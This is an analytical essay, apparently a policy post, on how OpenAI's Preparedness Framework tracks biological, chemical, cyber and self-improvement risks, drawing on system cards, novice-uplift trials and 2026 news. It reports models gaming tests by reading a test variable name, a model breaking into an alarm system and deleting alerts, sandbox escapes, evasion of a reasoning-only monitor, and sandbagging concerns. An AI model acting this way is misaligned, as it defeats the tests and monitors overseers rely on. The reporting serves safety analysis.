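Its tests for Critical capability are newer and rougher. Four of them ask a model to predict the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses, mostly using unpublished data so that the model can't have memorised the answers. Astra scored below OpenAI's mark on all four. Its closest result was 0.528 against a mark of 0.600, and on another test with the same mark it scored 0.40. OpenAI called the marks preliminary. It said those for the three newest tests were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test after noticing that some interim versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test software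 to work out how many correct answers to expect.

All four of these tests concern the design of something new, so none covers the other way to reach Critical, a model that runs the whole laboratory process by itself. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI added an exploratory test in which the model carried out a simulated laboratory project of several weeks with harmless organisms. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of the test, including the admission that the company doesn't yet know what score would be worrying. OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to draw dangerous ideas out of a version of the model without safeguards. They found it weak at combining known concepts into new threats.

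The risk is therefore more "measurable" at the High threshold than at Critical. At High, reasonably mature tests measure expert advice, which is one ingredient of the harm. At Critical, OpenAI can test some of the design work but has only begun to measure the automated route.

Even at High, a novice using a model that answers like an expert must still ask the right question, notice when an answer is wrong, and then do the work by hand to succeed. A written exam for the model doesn't test whether the novice can do any of these.

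### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested those missing steps directly. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were fairly close to OpenAI's idea of a novice. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

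The participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory. Using a harmless virus, they worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them procedures, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

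The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant.

This result does not show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, a range that includes almost any effect one might have expected beforehand.

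The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. On cell culture, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people in the AI group completed the step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

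The trial probably understates what a determined person could get from AI today. It used models from mid-2025, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to look at. Hong and colleagues wrote that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, the participants were given a working laboratory and its supplies, and they did each task separately. Someone attempting the real thing would also have to obtain the laboratory and supplies and join the steps into one project.

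Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models came to find them less helpful over the weeks, while people without them increasingly thought they were missing out. The models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got details wrong in the DNA task, and a beginner would struggle to notice these errors.

The trial complicates the "net new" criterion. Five people completed the core tasks without any AI model, using resources not very different from OpenAI's 2021 baseline, so a few novices could already do this kind of work if they had a laboratory. The question is how many more can now. The High threshold depends on whether the extra help is "meaningful", but OpenAI's framework gives no figure for that, so even a precise estimate of 1.4 wouldn't settle whether the threshold had been met.

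*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, reported a much more striking result. It compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where that comparison was possible.

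The two results are compatible. Advice from a model helps a great deal with producing a correct answer, and apparently less with keeping cells alive. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, so people were losing some of the available help even on tasks that involved no lab work. OpenAI's four tests for High are much closer to Zhang and colleagues' tasks than to laboratory work, so they are most informative about the part of the problem where AI already helps most.

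### High as a precaution

OpenAI began treating its models as High months before the results of either study came out. On 18 June 2025 it wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach High, although o3, one of its strongest models at the time, was still below that level. It planned laboratory studies with novices but decided to build the safeguards without waiting for them. Anthropic had taken a similar step a month earlier when it released Claude 4, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

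The first model to get the designation was ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI released it on 17 July 2025. The company said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed. The model did no better than its predecessors on virology troubleshooting. It had the best score so far on ProtocolQA, but still scored below the median expert. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models for biological risk, gave it ten questions that required searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5.

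Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts also spent several hours each with a version of the model that would not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an undergraduate would still lack practical skill and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. This raises doubt about the designation, because the High threshold describes roughly that undergraduate. The experts added that the real threat would come from a persistent, resourceful novice.

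OpenAI's stated reason was that earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and a series of steps that each look minor can together take a model over the threshold. The argument is sound, because a fixed baseline is meant to expose this kind of gradual increase in risk.

OpenAI has kept this designation for later models, including its GPT-5 reasoning model and all three models in the GPT-5.6 family. In September 2026 it concluded from the four tests above that GPT-6 Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", but said further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

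The latest determination is in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's conclusion that both new models "meet" the High threshold. There is little reason to read much into "meet", which sounds firmer than "treated as", since the card for GPT-6 Astra used both kinds of wording for the same finding. The evidence hadn't changed much. Mowshowitz noted that scores on the High tests had slipped slightly, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes with no distinct step up in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, some three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 21.6%.

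Neither new model reached Critical in this category. Mowshowitz doubted that either should have, but he wasn't confident, partly because he worried that a model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose.

The designation has had practical effects. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its automated filters switched off, refused 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models had refused all such requests under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had blocked such requests throughout, but filters can fail, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

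OpenAI's precaution also affects honest students, not just would-be attackers. By default, the company gives the general public high-level answers on sensitive biology and withholds the detailed steps. That seems justified while the alternative is a small chance of a catastrophe, but the precaution has now lasted 16 months and is hard to revise on the evidence that OpenAI mostly collects. Higher scores on the written tests would add little, since high scores don't prove that novices succeed. Only laboratory studies could settle the matter, and they take so long that the models they test are out of date by the time the results appear.

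I think the risk from biological and chemical weapons still counts as "measurable" in the sense that matters for the list, even though decisions about it keep going beyond the measurements. OpenAI can test an ability that closely tracks part of the danger, and researchers have shown that they can test the rest, but they can't yet get a precise answer quickly.

### Would chemical weapons qualify alone?

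OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, but it concentrates its testing on biology. In a footnote to the framework, OpenAI explains that biological threats are potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for the whole category. None of the eight tests behind its decision on GPT-6 Astra was a chemistry test.

The greater severity of biological threats is a good reason to test biology first, but not to infer from a model's biology score how much it could help with chemistry. The two fields share some general science, and a model that is good at troubleshooting in one may well be good at it in the other. However, growing living things and synthesising compounds require different skills, and a model could be better at either. OpenAI's footnote gives no evidence that the scores are correlated.

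Severity is a closer call for chemical weapons than for biological ones. A chemical doesn't reproduce or pass from person to person as an infection does, so the harm depends much more on how much the attacker makes and how well they spread it. Armies killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in the First World War, but the High threshold is about novices, who would have serious difficulty making large quantities. The criterion counts grave injuries as well as deaths, though, and it needs only one plausible threat model. A small group that used an AI model to produce a large amount, or to attack a crowded place, would probably be enough, so I expect chemical weapons to pass.

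Whether chemistry meets the "measurable" criterion depends on how one reads it. Chemistry passes if OpenAI only needs to be able to "construct or adopt" suitable tests, as the criterion says, because chemists could probably write troubleshooting questions like those used in biology. If a Tracked Category needs mature evaluations, as OpenAI suggested when it announced the framework, the published record for chemistry falls short. Chemistry easily meets the fifth criterion, since people would feel the effects of many chemical attacks immediately. It meets "net new" in the same way as biology, because AI could put a known weapon within a novice's reach.

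Biological and chemical risks share a category, and a category needs only one risk that meets all five criteria. A biological risk does, so chemical risks have never had to qualify on their own. This makes little difference at the moment. When OpenAI treats a model as High, the designation applies to the whole category, so the safeguards should cover chemical weapons too.

The pairing would matter more if OpenAI changed its mind about High. Suppose a large new trial showed that models give novices hardly any practical help in a biology laboratory. OpenAI has said that such studies could change its conclusion. Under the current rule, the requirement for safeguards against chemical misuse could then lapse too, even if nobody had tested a model's chemistry. Critical has a smaller gap, because its automated route mentions only biological threats. A model that could make a chemical weapon from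 start to finish by itself would reach Critical only if the result counted as a highly dangerous new threat.

OpenAI has already split this category by moving nuclear and radiological weapons to its research tier, so it could also assess chemistry separately. A small set of chemistry questions, with the same kind of expert baseline as the biology tests, would at least show whether the biology scores are a good guide to a model's chemistry ability.

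## Cybersecurity: an old harm made cheaper and larger

Criminals and governments were breaking into computers long before AI models could help them, and companies already insure against attacks and recover from most of them. Cybersecurity therefore fits the five criteria less neatly than biology does. It clearly meets the "plausible" criterion, because the routes from a break-in to serious harm are familiar and a model that writes software can help with some of the steps. How well it meets the other four depends on the type of attack.

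### The High and Critical thresholds

The category covers help with both attacking and defending computer systems, since the two require many of the same skills. A model has High capability if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit how many cyber operations people can run. OpenAI's two examples are automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets and automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI expects the harm at this level to be mostly more of what already happens. A large enough increase in attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

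A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many hardened critical systems, without human help. Hardened systems are ones that engineers have given extra layers of protection. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI fears that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

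The High threshold for cybersecurity has no baseline year, unlike the one for biology. "Existing bottlenecks" could mean the bottlenecks of 2025 or those that remain whenever OpenAI tests a model. The second reading would bring back the problem of a moving baseline.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, questioned both thresholds. He found High vague and pointed out that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work, which would be frightening without clearly counting as High. OpenAI's wording leaves some room for such a case to count, because it introduces automation with the word "including". He also thought Critical sounded extremely high. Less than 17 months after publishing the threshold, OpenAI concluded that one of its models had reached it.

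### Past losses and the severe-harm bar

NotPetya is usually called the costliest cyberattack on record. Russian military hackers released the malware in 2017, and it spread to companies around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) cites an estimate of more than £300 million (about $400 million) for the ransomware attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer.

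All of these are far below OpenAI's bar. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, NotPetya reached about 5% of it and the Binance theft about 3%. Reaching $200 billion would take roughly 500 attacks as costly as the one on Marks and Spencer. It is debatable whether the whole $6.3 billion from the Binance theft should count, because a theft moves money as well as doing damage. No publicly known cyberattack has killed thousands of people, either.

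The criterion requires only a plausible threat model, so the lack of a precedent doesn't rule cybersecurity out. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international financial systems.

The self-spreading exploit is the easiest to compare with past attacks. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, so machines with the update had some protection. If a similar attack used a zero-day, no machine would have that protection. Such an attack could plausibly do 20 times as much damage as NotPetya, especially if it destroyed data on systems that hospitals, ports and banks all use.

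A cyberattack could most directly cause mass casualties by hitting infrastructure, for example by cutting off power for a long time in winter. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But such attacks range from brief nuisances to disasters, and the warning gives no reason to expect thousands of deaths.

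OpenAI describes its financial scenario as having "multibillion-dollar consequences". The Binance theft was a multibillion-dollar loss, but it would have to be more than 30 times larger to count as severe under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI may have had something much bigger in mind, but the scenario as worded could fall well short of that definition.

Cybersecurity could also qualify if a model let criminals attack thousands of companies at once, but only if OpenAI would count the separate attacks together.

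Cybersecurity probably meets the "severe" criterion, but only because of possible attacks much larger than any so far. The case for biology is stronger because a contagious disease can spread to thousands of people on its own.

### The threat to OpenAI's own safeguards

OpenAI's second argument for severity is that a model could attack the company's own safeguards. OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach, and monitors them with other software. A model good at breaking into software might break out of a sandbox or disable a monitor. If it could also act for long periods without direction, OpenAI wrote, it could compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". For example, OpenAI might no longer be able to trust its biology results or stop the model from helping with a weapon.

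This is an indirect argument that cybersecurity meets the third criterion. Getting out of a sandbox doesn't injure anyone. The severe harm would come from what the model or its users did next, so cybersecurity would count as severe only because of other risks. OpenAI keeps some capabilities in its research tier for much the same reason, because they cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. It would be inconsistent to track cybersecurity on that reasoning alone.

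It is a much better argument for strong safeguards. It explains why cybersecurity is the category in which a High model requires protection against misalignment inside the company, and some evidence now supports it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to reach a goal on a simulated network without setting off too many alarms. The model set them off, used an oversight in the test's design to get into the alarm system, and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model kept trying similar things without success.

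OpenAI later built a test called Sandbox Bench from 22 pieces of software resembling those in its internal systems. Astra broke through 10 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke through one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these components, because other layers of containment surround them. In a separate test, the company told Astra to escape from deliberately weak sandboxes and disable a monitor while it worked on ordinary coding tasks. Astra sometimes went undetected by a second monitor that read only its written reasoning, but never by one that could also see its actions.

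These tests used prompted behaviour and mostly weak or partial defences, so they don't show that Astra could escape OpenAI's full set of controls. The Hugging Face breach shows that models can cause trouble in systems their developers never meant them to access.

### Patches, backups and the fifth criterion

Cyber harm can meet the fifth criterion because immediate harm is enough, and people would feel a power cut from a cyberattack at once. This is true even though cyber harm looks unusually easy to repair, since engineers can patch a flaw, rebuild a server and restore data from a backup.

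The harms behind the two thresholds differ on a more demanding reading of the fifth criterion, in which it also matters whether anyone would have time to step in. A growing volume of ordinary attacks would probably fail the criterion, because it would build up over months, much as fraud does. Security agencies would notice, and companies could improve their defences before the total became severe. An attack that spread by itself through a zero-day would pass, because it could do most of its damage before the software's maker had written a fix.

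A single risk presumably has to meet all five criteria. Cybersecurity seems to qualify because of the risk of a sudden, very large attack, which is closer to what OpenAI describes under Critical. The harm described under High is an increase in existing kinds of attacks, which might not have qualified cybersecurity for tracking on its own. The High threshold is therefore useful mainly as an earlier warning.

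Repairs can also take a long time, since a fix protects only those who install it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the agency told organisations to get ready for fixes that address "decades of technical debt". A small hospital or water company may not have the staff to keep up. Some losses can't be repaired, such as the theft of secrets or the death of a patient while a hospital's computers were down.

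AI should help with repairs too. After OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote reports and patches for the flaws it had found. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI currently favours attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker can tolerate an AI agent that often fails, but if a company lets one reconfigure its network to prevent an outage, the agent's mistakes could cause one.

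### High, as a precaution

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card*, from November 2025, rated that model below High for cybersecurity but predicted that models would reach that level soon. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

To decide what to test, OpenAI studied earlier cyber incidents that had caused severe harm by either of the High routes. It found that each incident had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI had one test for each skill.

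| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag (professional) | Solve competition puzzles by finding and exploiting weaknesses | About the same as its successor | No material change |
| CVE-Bench (34 challenges) | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications, reliably | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range (15 scenarios) | Carry out a whole operation on a simulated network | 53% | 80% |

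GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. It improved most clearly on Cyber Range, where it completed 12 scenarios and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed eight. The gain on CVE-Bench was about three attempts out of 102, too small to mean much, although OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough.

OpenAI considered success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. The puzzles have preplanned attack paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of longer attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them.

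OpenAI had no definitive evidence of High capability, but it couldn't rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Treating the model as High was the same kind of precaution that OpenAI had taken in biology, but later cyber results soon made the question of whether its models were really High seem rather dated.

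### Critical, with working exploits as evidence

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before after a few days of tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* noted that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber concerns.

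Astra's standout result is a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn information about known flaws into working exploits. The 41 flaws are in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100% even on the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

OpenAI suspected that this score was inflated, because the flaws were public and might have been in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and wrote far less text. It also found and exploited two zero-days that OpenAI hadn't known about. This is good evidence that memorization doesn't explain the whole result,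 though 20 flaws in one piece of software is a narrow sample.

OpenAI's experts then ran a test closer to the wording of the threshold. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which Astra produced in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

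Irregular's tests allow a more direct comparison with the previous model:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| The "Elite" challenges within FrontierCyber | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The published evidence supports this, but the conclusion is open to dispute. The threshold's wording includes "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's experts described success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular also reported zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone who reads "hardened"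 strictly could say that Astra fell short. The argument for still rating it Critical is that tests give only a lower bound, and a determined attacker could spend far more than 41 hours on one target.

### How well the tests track the harm

Cybersecurity is in one respect the most "measurable" of the risks OpenAI tracks. The model can carry out the dangerous step itself on an isolated machine, where testers can see whether the exploit works, whereas in biology it answers written questions. Testing is also much faster. OpenAI confirmed Critical capability less than a month after suspecting it, while its High rating in biology is still a precaution.

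These tests quickly become too easy, however. OpenAI used its capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench to justify its first High rating, but seven months later, by September, it had retired both because models had become too good at them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can't distinguish it from a stronger model. The UK's AI Security Institute has had a similar problem. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models have now solved the hardest simulated network it had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw.

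OpenAI can keep making new tests from newly discovered flaws, which are plentiful. It is harder to judge whether a working exploit would lead to severe harm. The damage depends on how many organisations use the software, how soon they notice, how fast they patch and what the attacker wants. OpenAI's cyber tests closely track the technical part of the danger, which is probably enough for the criterion, but they measure none of these other factors, so a model's score could double without the expected damage doubling.

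### Faster and cheaper attacks

Skilled teams could already find zero-days and break into well-defended companies in 2021, so AI can only create a "net new" risk by changing the scale of attacks, their cost or who can carry them out. Real attacks in the autumn of 2026 offer a first check on whether it has.

On 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining AI models with software frameworks designed for authorised security testing. Compared with people working without such tools, the frameworks were faster, searched more exhaustively, learned from failures at once and cost little to run at scale. They could now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once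 have gone unnoticed for years. The agency said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Old methods can still produce a net-new outcome, and the criterion allows for the kind of change the NCSC describes. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without changing what attackers want.

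The evidence is strongest on cost. Besides the NCSC's observations, Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. The evidence on scale is suggestive but vague, because it relies on the word "marked" rather than a figure. As late as 3 November, Martin reported that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that some security firms can't keep up with demand, but that others disagree.

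There is less evidence of new kinds of attacker. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were both using Artex, the framework that the NCSC currently considers the most prominent, but many such groups could already hack. Serious attacks by people with no hacking skill would be stronger evidence.

The Binance theft doesn't help much either, despite its size. The thieves hijacked one of the exchange's own AI tools, but security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that only this step was new and the others needed no AI.

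None of these attacks came close to severe harm, so they can't show that a severe and net-new outcome has occurred. They may not be the attacks OpenAI is most worried about. In February, OpenAI separated "frontier" operations, meaning sustained campaigns with effects such as disruption or large-scale financial damage, from conventional abuse such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware. Much of what the NCSC describes sounds more like conventional abuse. Yet OpenAI justifies the framework's High threshold by the growing volume of existing attacks, which would include conventional abuse. OpenAI would be clearer if it said whether the risk it tracks includes conventional abuse in very large amounts.

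The tests of Astra are better evidence for "net new" than the attacks are. Before frontier AI, experts could break into a hardened browser, but nobody could have given the job to a machine and found it done two days later. If that ability became widely available, many more people could attempt the kind of attack that only a few skilled groups can manage now. That is a forecast, as it was for biology, but in cybersecurity the tests have already shown that AI can do the technical work.

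### Misuse through a monitored service

Stein-Perlman thought this kind of misuse was relatively low-stakes, at least when a company offers a model through an API, which lets customers use the model without having a copy of it. The company can watch for abuse and withdraw the model. He expected that someone would probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone managed large-scale misuse.

OpenAI's first High safeguards relied on similar reasoning. Anyone who logged in had access to GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities by default. OpenAI monitored what people did, asked those who often made risky requests to prove their identity, and could cut off accounts that broke the rules.

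The events of 2026 partly support him. Small attacks came first, and the NCSC noticed them. It found the new frameworks easy to detect because they were noisy, but warned that future ones might be stealthier. No known catastrophe has come through a monitored service. Some of the year's most worrying incidents involved no malicious customer. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Stein-Perlman had been more concerned about misaligned models than about misuse, and these incidents make that priority look sensible.

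But noticing misuse helps only if someone can stop it. According to Martin, the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to the frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. Resellers are a problem even for monitored services, because they stand between the company and the attacker. The company can close a reseller's account, but it may not know who was behind the requests, and the attacker can buy access from someone else.

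The expectation that small misuse will come first is also less reassuring at the Critical level. A series of small attacks gives defenders time to react, but someone who uses a model to develop a single self-spreading exploit may do nothing visible until the day of the attack. The exploit also keeps working after the company closes the attacker's account. OpenAI also worries that an attacker could split the work into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several accounts.

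OpenAI evidently didn't want to rely on catching misuse of Astra afterwards. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. It also trained the model to resist manipulation. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests Astra didn't refuse would still have to get past separate filters and monitors.

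Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI admitted these limits would also delay legitimate work, including efforts to fix flaws before attackers find them. That delay is easier to justify while few others have a comparable model. Once a model as capable as Astra is available to download, attackers will have no reason to go through OpenAI's monitors, and making defenders wait for access will mostly help the attackers.

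## AI self-improvement: a risk that works through other risks

OpenAI tracks self-improvement mainly because rapid progress could leave it unable to manage any of the other risks. If a model helps OpenAI train its successor in half the usual time, the faster training doesn't hurt anyone by itself, but the successor might be able to do something dangerous before OpenAI has found out or prepared for it. Biology and cybersecurity are tracked mainly for a more direct reason, the attacks a model could make possible.

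### Splitting up "model autonomy"

In version 1, OpenAI assessed research ability under model autonomy, along with a model's ability to survive and copy itself. A model can have one of these abilities without the other. For example, it could make every engineer at OpenAI much faster while running only on the company's own computers and following instructions. Computer worms have copied themselves across the internet for decades without becoming more capable.

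In 2025, OpenAI gave two reasons for making self-improvement its own category. The first was a distinct risk that AI capabilities would improve so quickly that the change would be "hard-to-track", with severe consequences that would be difficult to foresee. The second was that it used different tests for self-improvement than for the rest of model autonomy. It moved the other parts of model autonomy to the research tier because their threat models weren't mature enough.

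Having different tests is a good reason to assess two abilities separately, but not a reason to track either one. The case for tracking self-improvement therefore depends on the risk itself. In one sentence, OpenAI called that risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It gave most of its supporting argument in the descriptions of the two thresholds.

### What OpenAI argued and what it assumed

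OpenAI argued that the risk is plausible because, as AI takes over more of the research, new abilities and dangers could appear faster, until OpenAI's ways of finding and reducing risks can't keep up. One of those dangers is that people lose control of the AI system.

Each step makes sense, but the explanation doesn't name a particular harm. It ends with oversight that no longer works, whereas OpenAI's threat model for biology ends with a novice making a known weapon. The criterion requires a causal pathway to a severe harm, and OpenAI can't easily identify one while also saying that the consequences are hard to predict. The best reply is that OpenAI already has threat models for the last step. A company that can't test its models in time could miss a dangerous ability in biology or cybersecurity, and either could lead to a catastrophe. Since OpenAI set no minimum probability, this pathway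 probably meets the criterion.

OpenAI mostly assumed that the risk from AI self-improvement is severe. It mentioned millions of deaths when describing the Critical threshold for biology, but gave no figure for deaths or economic damage for self-improvement. If rapid progress produced a model that could design new pathogens, and nobody noticed, the harm could be as bad as anything in the biology category. Losing control of a very capable system could be worse. But the harm depends on more steps than in biology, and any of them might not happen. AI research has to speed up a great deal, the safeguards have to fall behind, and then someone (or the model) has to cause the harm.

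AI self-improvement is "net new" almost by definition, because AI can't speed up AI research without AI. But faster AI progress alone wouldn't be new, since companies can also achieve it by buying more chips and hiring more people. The outcome needs to be described more specifically, as an acceleration far beyond what a company could get by hiring.

The argument that the harm is "irremediable" holds only in the worst case. OpenAI wrote "potentially irremediable", which is weaker than the criterion's requirement that the harm be inevitable once the outcome has happened. A company can stop an acceleration by no longer using the model for research, much as OpenAI paused some of its work with Astra in August 2026. But somebody has to notice in time and be willing to stop, which is difficult for a company racing its rivals. If people had lost control of the system, they might be unable to stop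 it.

For the remaining criterion, "measurable", OpenAI said only that its tests were distinct, but the criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A test of research skill can track the first step, in which AI speeds up the work. It can't show whether OpenAI's safety staff would keep up, since that also depends on how many of them there are, how much computing power they have and whether anyone listens to them. OpenAI also calls the acceleration "hard-to-track", which weakens its case that the risk is measurable.

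### Why it isn't in the research tier

OpenAI says it leaves some capabilities in the research tier because they "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could weaken existing safeguards. That reason largely fits self-improvement too, since a faster training program doesn't injure anyone and OpenAI's main worry is that its oversight would stop working.

The best argument for treating self-improvement differently is that it can create dangerous abilities as well as weaken the protections against them. If a model is good at hiding from monitors but can't do anything very harmful, OpenAI can wait until it reaches High capability in biology or cybersecurity and then require better safeguards. Waiting works less well for a model that speeds up AI research, because the dangerous ability may first appear in a later model, and OpenAI may have no category for it.

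Rapid progress also threatens the framework, which assumes that OpenAI has time to test a model and build safeguards for it. If a new generation of models arrived every four weeks, an assessment as long as the 25-day one of Astra's cyber abilities would end just before the next generation arrived. Laboratory trials with novices would take far too long.

However, OpenAI could make a similar argument for tracking sandbagging. A model that hid its abilities could invalidate the tests in every Tracked Category, and the company would have no High or Critical finding to trigger stronger safeguards. If damage to the whole framework is enough to justify tracking self-improvement, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for sandbagging, unless the difference is that sandbagging only hides an existing danger or is harder to measure.

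OpenAI may still need this category, even though it already tests each new frontier model for biology and cybersecurity. Those tests should catch a dangerous model produced by faster research if they keep pace and if the danger is one OpenAI has already named, but rapid progress makes both conditions doubtful.

Faster research could also make AI safer. A model that finds errors in training experiments can also find them in monitoring software, and a good assistant would help safety researchers as much as anyone else. Whether the overall risk rises depends partly on how a company divides the extra effort between safety and other research, which can't be determined by testing the model.

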